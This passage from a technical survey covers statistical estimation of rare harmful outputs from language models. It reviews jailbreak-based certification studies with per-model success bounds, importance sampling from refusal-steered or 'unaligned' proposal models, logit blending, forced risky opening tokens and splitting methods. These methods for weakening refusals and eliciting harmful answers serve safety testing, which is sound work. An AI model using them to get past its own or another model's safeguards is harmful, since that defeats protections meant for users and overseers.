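In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to social bias. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic group, such as male or female, and added the same random prefix to both. A detector checked the model's two responses for bias. The prefixes were random tokens, a known jailbreak mixed with instructions from other jailbreaks, or a jailbreak with noise added to its internal representation. They tested 250 pairs about gender and profession and 48 about racial stereotypes. Each certificate used 50 random prefixes at 95% confidence.

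On the gender prompts, Mistral-7B gave unbiased responses 100% of the time without a prefix. With the mixed jailbreaks, the average lower and upper bounds on its probability of an unbiased response were 0.22 and 0.42. For GPT-4, the bounds were 0.80 and 0.96, although it had given unbiased responses 99.9% of the time under the original jailbreak. Testing with only that jailbreak would have missed most of the bias.

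The best certificates in the study run from 0.93 to 1. They come from 50 unbiased results out of 50, so even a perfect score is compatible with bias in up to 7% of cases. Each certificate covers only one pair of prompts and one distribution of prefixes, and averaging the bounds over 250 pairs does not produce a 95% interval for the average. The detector also introduces error, since it agreed with human judgments of gender bias only 76% of the time.

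In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to conversations with several turns. They chose 68 harmful goals, 28 involving chemical or biological weapons and 40 involving cybercrime. For each goal, they collected 100 related but less harmful questions and linked those with similar meanings. They then generated conversations in four ways. Two followed the links between questions, and one of these ended close to the harmful goal. A third picked questions at random and sometimes added a jailbreak. The fourth tended to move closer to the goal after the model answered and further away after it refused.

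For each goal and method they sampled 50 conversations, and GPT-4o judged whether any reply revealed the harmful information. The table gives the median 95% bounds across goals, for whichever of the four methods was most successful against each model:

| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.013 to 0.165 | 0.001 to 0.106 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.001 to 0.106 | 0.195 to 0.467 |
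| gpt-oss-120b | 0.101 to 0.337 | 0.318 to 0.607 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.212 to 0.488 | 0.432 to 0.718 |
| Mistral Large | 0.554 to 0.821 | 0.652 to 0.892 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.554 to 0.821 | 0.721 to 0.935 |

Fifty conversations are enough to show that a model is dangerous, but far too few to show that it is safe. DeepSeek-R1's lower bound of 0.721 on cybercrime is strong evidence of a serious weakness. The lowest interval in the study, for Nova Premier on cybercrime, runs from 0 to 0.071, which is the interval for any test with no successes in 50 conversations. Lowering that upper bound to 0.0001 would take about 37,000 conversations without a success for each goal and method.

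In the adaptive method, Wang and colleagues handle the dependence between turns by counting each whole conversation as one trial. They draw the conversations independently, so the binomial bound remains valid, but it covers only this style of adaptation.

The same bound can certify a safeguard, and *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies it to the share of attacks that a filter misses. The n in the formula counts only malicious examples, so adding thousands of harmless ones does not tighten the bound. The paper also keeps the examples used to write candidate prompts for the filter separate from those used to certify them. Otherwise a prompt could look safe because its writer had tailored it to the test.

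*BEAVER* (2025) combines sampling with exact calculation. For each prompt, it computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the model's answer meets a requirement, and uses them to classify the prompt as risky, safe or open. A Clopper-Pearson interval from 300 prompts estimates the share of the whole distribution that the method would classify as risky. Some open prompts may also be risky, so the true share of risky prompts could be above the interval's upper end.

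Nazeri and colleagues focus on the lower bound for a single prompt, which under direct sampling stays at zero until a harmful output appears. They steer the model towards harmful answers, then use the original model's token probabilities to calculate exactly how likely it was to write each one. Adding the probabilities of the distinct harmful answers gives a lower bound on the query risk with no sampling error, regardless of how the search found them. The bound cannot show that a prompt is safe, because answers the search did not find may also be harmful.

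## Sampling from a less safe version of the model

An answer that the deployed model gives once in 10,000 tries may be common in a version of the same model with weaker refusals. A tester can sample from that version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the deployed model divided by its probability under the less safe version. This is importance sampling, with the less safe version as the proposal and the deployed model as the target. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, says that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also produce estimates with infinite variance.

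### The weighted estimate

Take one fixed query. Let P(y) be the probability that the target model answers with the text y, and let h(y) be 1 if the judge counts y as harmful and 0 otherwise. The query risk p is the total probability of all harmful outputs:

p = Σ P(y) h(y)

Let Q(y) be the probability that the proposal writes y. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

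p = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × h(y)

The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from the proposal. The ratio w(y) = P(y)/Q(y) is the weight of an output. The tester draws n outputs from the proposal, adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by n:

estimate = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ)

Each term has mean p, so the estimate is unbiased for any n. If the target writes a certain harmful answer once in a million samples and the proposal writes it once in a thousand, each appearance in the proposal's samples counts as a thousandth of a success.

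Language models suit this method because the tester can compute the weights exactly. Running the same text through both models gives two probabilities for every token, and the weight is the product of their ratios. The target's probabilities must be computed with the deployment's temperature and other decoding settings, or the estimate will apply to a different system. Long answers are a problem because small differences between the models multiply. For example, a ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 tokens gives a weight of about 17,000.

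The derivation requires Q(y) to be above zero for every harmful output that the target can write. Angell and colleagues state a stricter condition, that the proposal must cover everything the target can write. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) requires coverage only of the rare event, which is enough because harmless outputs add nothing to the sum. If the proposal cannot write some of the harmful outputs, the estimate converges to the total probability of the harmful outputs it can write, and more draws do not correct the error.

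The best possible proposal writes only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the target does:

Q*(y) = P(y) h(y) / p

Every weight then equals p, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, credit this classical choice to Kahn and Marshall. Q* shows what a good sampling distribution should approximate, but it can't be used directly in practice. Its formula contains the unknown p, and the obvious way to sample from it is to run the target until it gives a harmful answer, which takes 1/p attempts on average.

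### What determines the error

Let r be the share of proposal draws that are harmful. Let c be the coefficient of variation of the weights among those harmful draws, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Then

relative standard error = √( [(1 + c²)/r − 1] / n )

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) splits the expression in square brackets into two parts. The first, (1 − r)/r, is large when the proposal seldom produces the event. The second, c²/r, is large when the weights are uneven. The weights are even only if the proposal makes every harmful output more likely by the same factor.

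Suppose the true risk is 0.0001, 20% of proposal draws are harmful, and the weights of those harmful draws average 0.0005 with a coefficient of variation of 2. The estimate is right on average, since 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0001. The expression in brackets is 5/0.2 − 1 = 24, so 500 draws give a relative error of √(24/500), or about 22%. Direct sampling would need about 208,000 draws for the same accuracy. The table varies the proposal, with the risk fixed at 0.0001 and the number of draws at 500.

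| Harmful share of draws | Coefficient of variation | Relative error | Direct draws for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 9% | 1.25 million |
| 20% | 2 | 22% | 208,000 |
| 40% | 3 | 22% | 208,000 |
| 20% | 10 | 100% | 9,900 |

Doubling the share of harmful draws from 20% to 40% does not make the estimate more precise if the coefficient of variation of their importance weights rises from 2 to 3. A proposal model that almost always gives harmful answers can therefore be worse than one that gives them less often, if its harmful answers are unlike those the target model would give.

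### Harmful outputs that the proposal misses

The tester has to estimate the coefficient of variation from the sampled weights, and that estimate can be badly misleading. Suppose the harmful probability in the example is split equally between answers in ordinary prose and answers in computer code, at 0.00005 each. The proposal produces harmful prose in 20% of draws but harmful code in only one draw in a million.

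In 500 draws, the chance of seeing any harmful code is 0.05%. The tester will almost certainly see only harmful prose, in about 100 of the draws. The weights of these outputs now average 0.00025, because they represent half as much probability as before, so the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true risk. If the weights' coefficient of variation is still 2, the calculated relative error is still 22%, and a 95% interval would run from about 0.00003 to 0.00007, which excludes the true risk.

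The estimator is still unbiased because rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates. In about one test in 2,000, a piece of harmful code appears with a weight of around 50 and raises the estimate to 0.1, a thousand times the true risk. These overestimates bring the true relative standard error to about 2,200%. For the code answers, importance sampling is 50 times worse than direct sampling, which would find one about every 20,000 draws.

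The gap in coverage can't be detected from the effective sample size either. For m harmful draws, the effective sample size is the squared sum of their weights divided by the sum of their squared weights, or about m/(1 + c²). Here it is about 20 for the 100 harmful draws, the same as when the proposal covered everything.

Chatterjee and Diaconis call a variance computed from the same draws an inherently unreliable test of convergence. They relate the number of draws needed to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here D is the average of log(Q*(y)/Q(y)) over harmful outputs sampled from the target. The number of draws needed is roughly e^D, provided that this logarithm does not vary too much between harmful outputs. For direct sampling, e^D is 1/p.

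Beh and colleagues give an exact condition that does not need this proviso. For the estimate to be reliable, the number of draws must be much larger than an output's weight divided by p, for nearly all harmful outputs the target writes. In the example, half of the target's harmful outputs are code, for which this figure is 50 / 0.0001 = 500,000, so 500 draws are far too few. Checking the condition requires harmful outputs from the target, which the tester lacks.

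### Shifting the model's activations

For the five open models in their experiment with 10,000 answers per request, Angell and colleagues built proposals using activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes while processing text, called activations. Earlier research had found a direction in these activations associated with refusal, and shifting them along it makes refusals less common. A larger shift produces more harmful answers but takes the proposal further from the target, so the weights become more uneven.

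Two further settings bring the proposal closer to the target again. One mixes the models at every token. If a is the target's share of the mixture, the software draws each token from

(1 − a) × steered probability + a × target probability

When a is above zero, the proposal can produce any answer that the target can. This coverage is only formal, because the weight on an answer of T tokens can still be as large as (1/a)^T, which is about a million when a = 0.5 and T = 20.

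The other setting is the switching point, where the target takes over from the steered model after the opening tokens. From then on the two probabilities are identical, so their ratio is 1 and the weight depends only on the opening. This works well if the opening words largely decide whether the model refuses, because the target then completes the answer much as it would have anyway.

To choose the shift, the mixture and the switching point, Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which looks for the available proposal with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal Q*. This is the same as looking for the proposal that gives the highest average log-probability to the target's harmful outputs. Since those outputs are rare, the method estimates the average by importance sampling too. Angell and colleagues drew k outputs using randomly chosen settings, weighted each one, and scored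 every candidate proposal Q by

score = (1/k) Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ) log Q(yᵢ)

The search scores every candidate on the same outputs, so comparing them takes no new sampling. It used 10% of the requests to select one proposal per model, which was then used for all the requests. In a comparison at 500 draws per request, the selected proposal had the lowest squared error for every model. But the score includes only harmful outputs that appeared during the search, so a proposal's score is no worse if it misses a type of harmful output that no candidate produced.

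### How well the steered proposals worked

The main test used the same requests, judge and cut-off as that experiment. Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 outputs per request from the proposal and compared the estimates with those from 10,000 direct draws. The two agreed closely for most requests. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than direct sampling. It could estimate risks of around 0.0001 with 500 draws, and with that many draws it found more requests with a non-zero risk than direct sampling did with 1,000.

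The saving is much smaller than the 400-fold saving in the worked example. At a risk of 0.0001, the formula gives a 20-fold saving if 20% of draws are harmful and the coefficient of variation is 10. This is only a rough guide because the requests in the test had many different risks, but it suggests that real weights are very uneven.

The comparison provides little evidence about risks below 0.0001, because Angell and colleagues left out every request with no harmful answer in the 10,000 direct draws. For Olmo-3-7B, that was more than 80% of requests. The reference figures just above that limit are also poor. A request with a true risk of 0.00002 stays in the comparison only if at least one draw is harmful, which makes its reference figure at least five times too high.

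Some of the estimates are far too low to check by direct sampling. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated risk was 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. A proposal that missed the most likely kind of harmful answer could produce the same figures.

Angell and colleagues also tested two kinds of bad answer to harmless questions: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). They used 20 leading questions for each, such as one about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, a fictional animal. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for the unwanted trait, and an answer counted if both scores were at least 50. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size.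 Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

The method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot apply it to a closed model. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a capable misaligned model might produce harmful answers that the judge does not recognise. Their datasets are small and fixed because they needed questions on which direct sampling would produce some failures. They tested only single-turn queries and models that do not write out their reasoning before answering. The mathematics extends to reasoning models, but each sample's weight would have to include every reasoning token, and over thousands of tokens the weights could become extremely uneven. Testing multi-turn conversations would also require a simulated user.

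Liu and colleagues also point out that a proposal designed for one definition of the rare event may fail if the definition changes. A tester who replaces the judge may therefore need a new proposal.

### Training the proposal

Yang and colleagues object that Angell's method needs examples of the behaviour to set up the steering and harmful outputs to tune it, and that both are hard to get when the behaviour is very rare. The objection is weaker for jailbreaks than for sycophancy and hallucination, where the steering did rely on examples of bad answers. For jailbreaks, the refusal direction comes from comparing harmful and harmless requests, which are easy to collect, and a model with weakened refusals often produces the harmful answers needed for tuning.

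Their own method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a proposal without such examples. The proposal starts as a copy of the target, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If the event never appears in a sample, a yes-or-no judge gives every sample the same score, which provides no signal for adjusting the parameters. The method therefore uses a surrogate, a score that varies smoothly and tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is that a certain word appears, the surrogate is the average log-probability of that word over all positions in the output. A surrogate that is too broad wastes some draws on outputs where the event does not occur, but one that is too narrow is worse because some outputs where the event does occur then get very large weights.

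Each training step draws 128 outputs from the current proposal and adjusts the parameters to increase

average surrogate − λ × divergence from the target

The number λ controls the penalty for moving away from the target. If λ is too small, the proposal produces the event in only a few easy ways, and if it is too large, the event stays rare. The method sets λ automatically, using the ratio of the effective sample size to the number of draws. While fewer than 10% of the outputs contain the event, the goal is a ratio of 0.005 over the whole batch. Above 10%, the goal is 0.1 among the outputs that contain the event, which corresponds to a coefficient of variation of 3. If the ratio is below the goal, λ increases. Training stops after 300 steps, and the method then computes the estimate using fresh draws from the finished proposal.

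The variance of the weights is hard to penalise directly because the largest weights belong to outputs that the proposal almost never produces. A batch of 128 will usually contain none of them, so the variance will look small. Yang and colleagues found that a KL penalty gave more even weights. They also caution that the effective sample size cannot show whether the proposal covers event outputs it has not yet produced.

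### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues needed rare events with known probabilities to check the method. In most of their tests, the event is that a chosen token appears in an output of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. The target model assigns that token a probability at every position, even when it samples a different one. They sum these probabilities up to the token's first appearance in each output, then average the sums over about a million ordinary outputs. This gives the event's probability to within about 1%, even when that probability is near one in a billion.

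The study covers 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. For some of the GPT-2 Small results, the table shows how many draws were needed for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. The first row is a geometric mean over ten tokens, and the other rows are single events in outputs of ten tokens. The last column compares total compute, including training, and a figure below 1 means direct sampling used less.

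| Event | Probability | Direct draws | Draws after training | Saving in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen token within 50 tokens | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order | 1.25 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| "the", "was", "and" in that order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017-fold |

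For the single tokens, the method reduced about 25 days of computing to 37 minutes. For the most common event in the table, training made the method use 59 times more computing than direct sampling. Among the ordered sequences, the method began to save computing once the probability fell to about 3 in 100,000. Events that allowed any order were harder than ordered ones because the proposal has to cover all six orders.

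An estimate within a factor of ten is imprecise, but it may be enough to tell a risk of one in a million from one in a billion. With only 128 draws after training, 95% of estimates for the rarest single-token events on GPT-2 Small were typically within a factor of about 15. For 10-token outputs of similar rarity, Gemma-2 needed 1,445 draws, compared with 349 for GPT-2 Small. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary may be one reason.

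The cross-entropy method performed poorly when used to train a whole proposal. In one version, two tokens, with probabilities of about 11 and 2 in a million, each appeared only once in 64,000 draws from the trained proposal. Another version concentrated on sequences it had already seen and severely underestimated the probabilities. Angell and colleagues used the method only to choose a few settings for a proposal that already gave harmful answers often, so these failures do not contradict their results.

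None of the 319 events is a jailbreak success. Harmful advice can take many forms, and no simple surrogate covers them all. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues used a proposal trained to produce the word "connect" to estimate the probability of events that also allowed other words or required additional ones. The error grew in both cases. A surrogate for harmful advice would probably match its event less well than these did, so the savings in the table may not carry over to jailbreaks.

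### Extrapolating from blended models

A less safe model can also help without any weights. At each token, a language model produces raw scores called logits, which the software converts into probabilities. A tester can blend the logits of the two models:

blended logits = α × target logits + (1 − α) × less safe logits

Setting α = 0 gives the less safe model, and setting α = 1 gives the target. The tester measures the share of harmful answers at values of α where such answers are common, plots the logarithm of that share against α, fits a straight line and extends it to α = 1.

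On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, the points lay close to a straight line wherever the share was below 50%. The test used harmful requests from HarmBench, another public benchmark, that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to pick out those it would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. Extrapolation did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs. It also did better than importance sampling, although that method used the less safe model itself as the proposal, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues used. The task only requires ranking the requests correctly by risk, so the 30-fold reduction in outputs does not measure how accurate the estimated probabilities are.

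The logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer should follow a nearly straight line in α if harmful answers are rare and a single choice between two tokens decides whether the model refuses. The log odds of that choice equal the difference between the two tokens' logits, and blending changes this difference at a constant rate with α. When harmful answers are rare, the logarithm of their probability is close to the log odds, so it is nearly straight too. Real answers involve many choices, however, and their combined effect may not be a straight line.

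The line can also extrapolate the wrong kind of failure. Suppose the less safe model gives one type of harmful answer half the time, and the target gives it once in a million tries. Both models give a second type once in 100,000 tries. A few hundred outputs from each blend will show only the first type. Even a perfect extrapolation of that type will predict a risk of one in a million, when the true risk is 11 in a million. With so few draws, importance sampling from the less safe model would usually miss the second type too, but several hundred thousand draws would reveal it and correct the estimate. Drawing more outputs from blends near the less safe model would mostly make the tester more confident in the wrong line. Blends close enough to the target to reveal the second type would need about as many draws as direct sampling.

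## Redirecting samples while the output is being written

Importance sampling and blending both need a second, less safe model, but multilevel splitting can draw every token from the deployed model. It saves effort by checking unfinished samples, copying those that have moved towards the rare event and dropping some of the others.

### Turning one small probability into several larger ones

Kahn and Harris described splitting in 1951, in work on how many particles get through a barrier. Nearly all simulated particles stop or turn back close to the surface, so a program that follows each one from start to finish spends most of its time on particles that had little chance of getting through. With splitting, the program replaces any particle that passes a set depth with several copies. Each copy counts for a fraction of the original and continues on its own random path.

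The method rests on a chain of events E₁, E₂ and so on, each of which can happen only if the one before it has happened. The probability of the last event is then a product:

P(E₆) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ given E₁) × … × P(E₆ given E₅)

If each of the six factors is 0.1, the product is one in a million. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 samples at each level. About 100 reach the next level, and the tester copies them until there are 1,000 again. By the direct-sampling formula, the squared relative error of each factor is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. If the errors at different levels are independent, their squares roughly add up to 0.054, which gives a relative error of about 23%. This takes 6,000 samples, while direct sampling needs about 18 million for the same accuracy. For an event of one in a billion, nine levels and 9,000 samples give an error of about 28%, while direct sampling needs about 12 billion.

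These figures are idealised. Copies share the text written before they were copied, so the 1,000 samples at the fifth level may all descend from a handful at the first. The calculation also assumes that every sample that reaches a level has the same chance of reaching the next. If most of the later successes come from a few unusual samples, the tester may drop those by accident and copy the others.

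Testers rarely know in advance where to put the levels. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes an adaptive version of splitting that sets each threshold from the scores of the current samples. It discards the samples below the threshold, copies the rest, and randomly changes the copies so that they differ, without letting them fall below the threshold. That paper applies splitting to a model's activations, and Eshra and colleagues apply it to prompts and responses together. For a single fixed query, the obvious stages are successive points in the output as the model writes it. Methods that copy and drop samples like this belong to a family called sequential Monte Carlo, which Johansen (2022) presents alongside splitting in *Sequential Monte Carlo and Rare Events*.

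### The prefix value

Unlike a particle's depth in a barrier, a half-written answer may not show how far it has got towards a harmful result. The fake-passport answer from Llama-3.1-8B began with general information and a legal warning before it turned to instructions. A judge reading only the opening would have seen little to distinguish it from a refusal. Liu and colleagues point out that harm scores in general measure how harmful the text already is, so early on they give similar values to partial outputs that later turn out very differently.

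The tester would like to know the prefix value, which is the probability that an output will be harmful given how it begins:

V(y₁ … yₜ) = P(output is harmful, given that it begins y₁ … yₜ)

The prefix value V starts as the query risk and ends, after the last token, as 1 if the answer is harmful or 0 if it isn't. Until then, V equals the average of its possible values after the next token, weighted by the model's probabilities for those tokens. For example, suppose a model opens with "Sure" in one answer in 1,000, 10% of those answers are harmful, and every other opening leads to a refusal. V is then 0.1 after "Sure" and 0 after any other opening, so the query risk is 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.0001.

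A tester who knew V exactly could multiply each token's probability by V after the token and divide by V before it. In the example, the probability of "Sure" would rise from 0.001 to 0.001 × 0.1/0.0001, which is 1. Adjusting every token this way would give Q*, the ideal proposal for importance sampling. But computing V exactly means adding up the probabilities of all harmful continuations, which is the original problem. Practical methods either approximate V or use something that varies with it.

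### Dangerous openings behind a safe answer

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, estimated prefix values after a single token. They sent three open models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, with no jailbreak text added. For each request, they listed the 100 most likely first tokens of the answer, forced the model to begin with each one, and sampled 100 continuations at temperature 0.8. A Qwen model judged whether each output attempted to comply. Zhou and Wang call the resulting set of estimates a risk landscape.

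For many requests, the most likely opening token led to no harmful output in 100 tries. The table shows how many of these apparently safe requests had at least one other opening token, among the 100 tested, that led to harmful output at least half the time.

| Model | Apparently safe requests with a high-risk opening |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 34.5% |

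These requests may still not be dangerous in ordinary use, because the model may almost never choose the risky opening. Across all 100 unaltered requests, the average risk on Gemma 4 was 14% when every opening counted equally, but 3.5% when openings were weighted by how likely the model was to choose them. Zero harmful outputs in 100 tries is also weak evidence that the most likely opening is safe, since its risk could still be about 3%.

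The prefix value can rise from near zero to above 0.5 within one token. This is encouraging for splitting, because the samples worth copying may already differ from the rest at an early checkpoint, but they are hard to recognise because a judge can tell little from one word. Zhou and Wang's procedure needs up to 10,000 outputs per request, as many as the direct-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues, so it can be used to study prefix values but does not reduce the number of samples needed.

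### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train functions to approximate the prefix value, up to a constant factor. They call these twist functions. The sampler works on a set of K partial outputs and repeats three steps for each token:

1. It extends every partial output by one token, drawn from a proposal.
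2. It gives each partial output a weight, which is large if the new token has raised the twist value.
3. It draws K partial outputs from the set, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Promising ones may appear several times, and others disappear.

With ψ for the twist value, P for the deployed model and Q for the proposal, the weight at step t is

wₜ = [P(new token)/Q(new token)] × [ψ(with new token)/ψ(without it)]

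At the last token, the judge's actual verdict, 1 or 0, replaces the twist value in the numerator. The estimated query risk is the product of the average weights at each step.

Bad twist functions cannot bias this estimate. Each intermediate twist value along an output appears once in a numerator and once in the next denominator, so these values cancel and leave only the ordinary importance weight and the judge's verdict. But bad twists can make the estimate very noisy, because the sampler then copies partial outputs that won't become harmful and drops those that would have.

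The proposal can be the deployed model, but Zhao and colleagues warn that this may require a large K. They get better results by multiplying the model's probability for each next token by the twist value of the text with that token added. If the twists were perfect, this would be the ideal proposal described above.

Zhao and colleagues also give a way to check the sampler. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate is on average too low, so averaging the logarithms over many runs gives a lower bound on the logarithm of the true probability. They can also construct an upper bound if they have one harmful output drawn exactly from the model's own distribution of harmful outputs. The gap between the bounds limits how far the distribution of the sampler's harmful outputs can differ from the model's. For a jailbreak, the simplest way to get an exact draw is to sample the model directly until a harmful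 output appears, which takes a million attempts on average if the risk is one in a million. The check is therefore much more practical for common failures than for rare ones, which are the failures testers most need it for.

In August 2026, four of the five researchers behind Weighted Ensemble published an adaptive multilevel version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Liu and colleagues group it with methods that construct a separate proposal.

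### Rewriting finished outputs

Another approach starts with a complete output and keeps changing it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses transition path sampling, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that chemists developed for simulating molecules. The method cuts the output at some point, has the model write a new ending, and compares the scores of the old and new texts. It usually accepts the new text if its score is more extreme, and sometimes if its score is less extreme. If it rejects the new text, it keeps the old one and tries again.

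In a conference talk, Dorman and colleagues illustrated this with the prompt "The sky is" and a score for how hard a text is to read. The first text, "The sky is blue and cloudy. What day is it?", scores −3.86. A new ending, "blue, radiant and dazzling", scores 2.26, and the method accepts it with certainty. The next candidate, "blue, radiant and cloudy", scores lower, at 0.91, so the method accepts it with probability 0.87.

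After enough steps, each text y appears with a frequency proportional to

P(y) × e^(b × score)

where b sets how strongly the method favours high scores. Dorman and colleagues ran chains with several values of b, both positive and negative, and added 200,000 ordinary samples. A reweighting technique called MBAR then combined all the samples and corrected for the different values of b, which gave probabilities under the original model.

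They tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model with a few million parameters that writes children's stories. They scored text by how hard it is to read and by the probability the model assigns to it, and treated unusually high or low scores as the rare events. Neither score measures harm. For each score, direct sampling and the new method generated roughly 400 million tokens each. The new method could estimate probability densities several orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could, and its confidence intervals in the tails were much narrower relative to the estimates.

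Successive texts in a chain overlap, so the samples are not independent, and the starting text may influence them for many steps. Dorman and colleagues discarded the first 10% of each chain's samples and any stage that failed a standard convergence test. Even so, doubling the number of steps changed some tail estimates by almost 100%. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

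Some of the hardest texts to read were mostly one syllable repeated dozens of times, yet the model gave them a high probability. A chain that reached such a text tended to stay there because it rejected almost every new ending, so Dorman and colleagues capped the readability score at 15.

Jailbreaks would be harder for this method because most judges give nearly every output from a well-defended model the lowest score. Without differences in score, the chain can't favor a new refusal that is closer to compliance than the last one. Dorman and colleagues suggest constructing a smoother score that rises as the property of interest becomes more likely. Their basic method has the advantage of requiring only that the model can be made to continue a partial answer, without access to its weights or token probabilities.

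### Weighted Ensemble

Weighted Ensemble, which Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other, requires no training and no proposal. Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models. It starts with N empty outputs, called walkers, each with a weight of 1/N, and repeats three steps at a series of checkpoints:

- **Propagate.** The deployed model extends every walker to the next checkpoint. The weights do not change.
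- **Bin.** The method groups walkers that seem to have similar prospects of becoming harmful.
- **Resample.** Each occupied bin gets a number of places, and Liu and colleagues give all bins about the same number. For a bin with total weight W and n places, the method draws n walkers from the bin, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Each one drawn gets a weight of W/n.

When the outputs are complete, the estimate is the total weight of the harmful ones.

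For the model that opens with "Sure" once in 1,000 answers, we would expect one of 1,000 walkers, with a weight of 0.001, to have done so at the first checkpoint. With two bins, one for "Sure" and one for everything else, the method splits this walker into 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.000002. It reduces the other 999 walkers to 500 with a combined weight of 0.999. About 10% of the "Sure" copies then become harmful, and the combined weight of these 50 outputs gives an estimate of 0.0001, which is the true risk.

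The copying does not bias the estimate because it leaves the expected weight of every partial output unchanged. The method draws a walker of weight w an average of n × w/W times and gives each copy weight W/n, so the expected total weight of the copies is w. Propagation causes no bias either, because a prefix value equals the average of the values that can follow it. The expected total of weight times prefix value therefore stays constant. This total equals the query risk at the start and the estimate at the end. The proof holds for any bins and any number of places, as long as the method chooses them using only what has happened up to that checkpoint.

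An unbiased estimate can still be very uncertain. In 37% of runs of the example, none of the 1,000 walkers opens with "Sure", so the estimate is zero. Over many runs, the relative standard error is about 100%. Direct sampling has a relative error of 316% with 1,000 outputs and would need almost 10,000 to reach 100%. Nearly all of the method's error comes from the first token, before it copies anything.

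The choice of bins determines how much noise resampling adds. For each bin, the added variance is

(W²/n) × variance of the prefix values within the bin

Bins therefore work best if they group partial outputs with similar prefix values, even if those values are unknown. At the early checkpoints, Liu and colleagues cluster walkers with similar model activations, because other research has found that activations can predict the safety of an answer before the text reveals it. At later checkpoints, where more of the answer is visible, they bin by the harm score instead.

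### Comparisons with equal sample budgets

Liu and colleagues compared their method with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and with Angell and colleagues' importance sampling. The first task used TinyStories-33M and a prompt about a girl who finds a huge cabinet. The rare event was a story that a toxicity classifier scored above a threshold. Sampling 1,048,576 stories directly gave an estimated probability of 12.4 in a million. Each method had 14,336 samples per run, and the results cover 40 random seeds.

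The last column shows the variance of direct sampling with the same budget divided by the variance of the method, so a figure below 1 means direct sampling was more precise. Liu and colleagues give this figure only for Weighted Ensemble. The first two entries come from applying the same formula to the spreads they report.

| Method | Mean estimate, per million | Standard deviation across seeds, per million | Runs with an estimate of zero | Efficiency against direct sampling |
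|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 13.7 | 43.1 | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 16.7 | 37.2 | 10.9% | 0.63 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 21.4 | 70.0 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Weighted Ensemble, harm score only | 18.6 | 47.9 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 12.9 | 20.0 | 2.9% | 2.16 |

The standard deviation is larger than the mean for every method, so a single run could easily be wrong by a factor of several. The best version of Weighted Ensemble is only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and the version that used the harm score throughout was considerably less efficient than direct sampling. Two other versions that used activations had efficiencies of 2.02 and 1.01. Liu and colleagues selected the best version and these two from a larger set of layers and switching points, so the best figure probably overstates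 the method's efficiency.

Weighted Ensemble is clearly better than direct sampling at avoiding estimates of zero. Direct sampling with 14,336 stories would find no toxic story in about 84% of runs, compared with 2.9% for the best version of Weighted Ensemble. A tester who can do only one run with that version would therefore very likely at least learn that toxic stories are possible, and see examples of them.

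Liu and colleagues also report how far each mean was from the reference value, with differences of 1% to 4% for the versions using activations. These differences are too small to be informative, because both the reference and the means are uncertain. The reference probability of 0.0000124 corresponds to 13 toxic stories out of 1,048,576, so its relative error is about 28%. For the best version, a standard deviation of 20.0 per million over 40 seeds gives the mean a standard error of about 3.2 per million.

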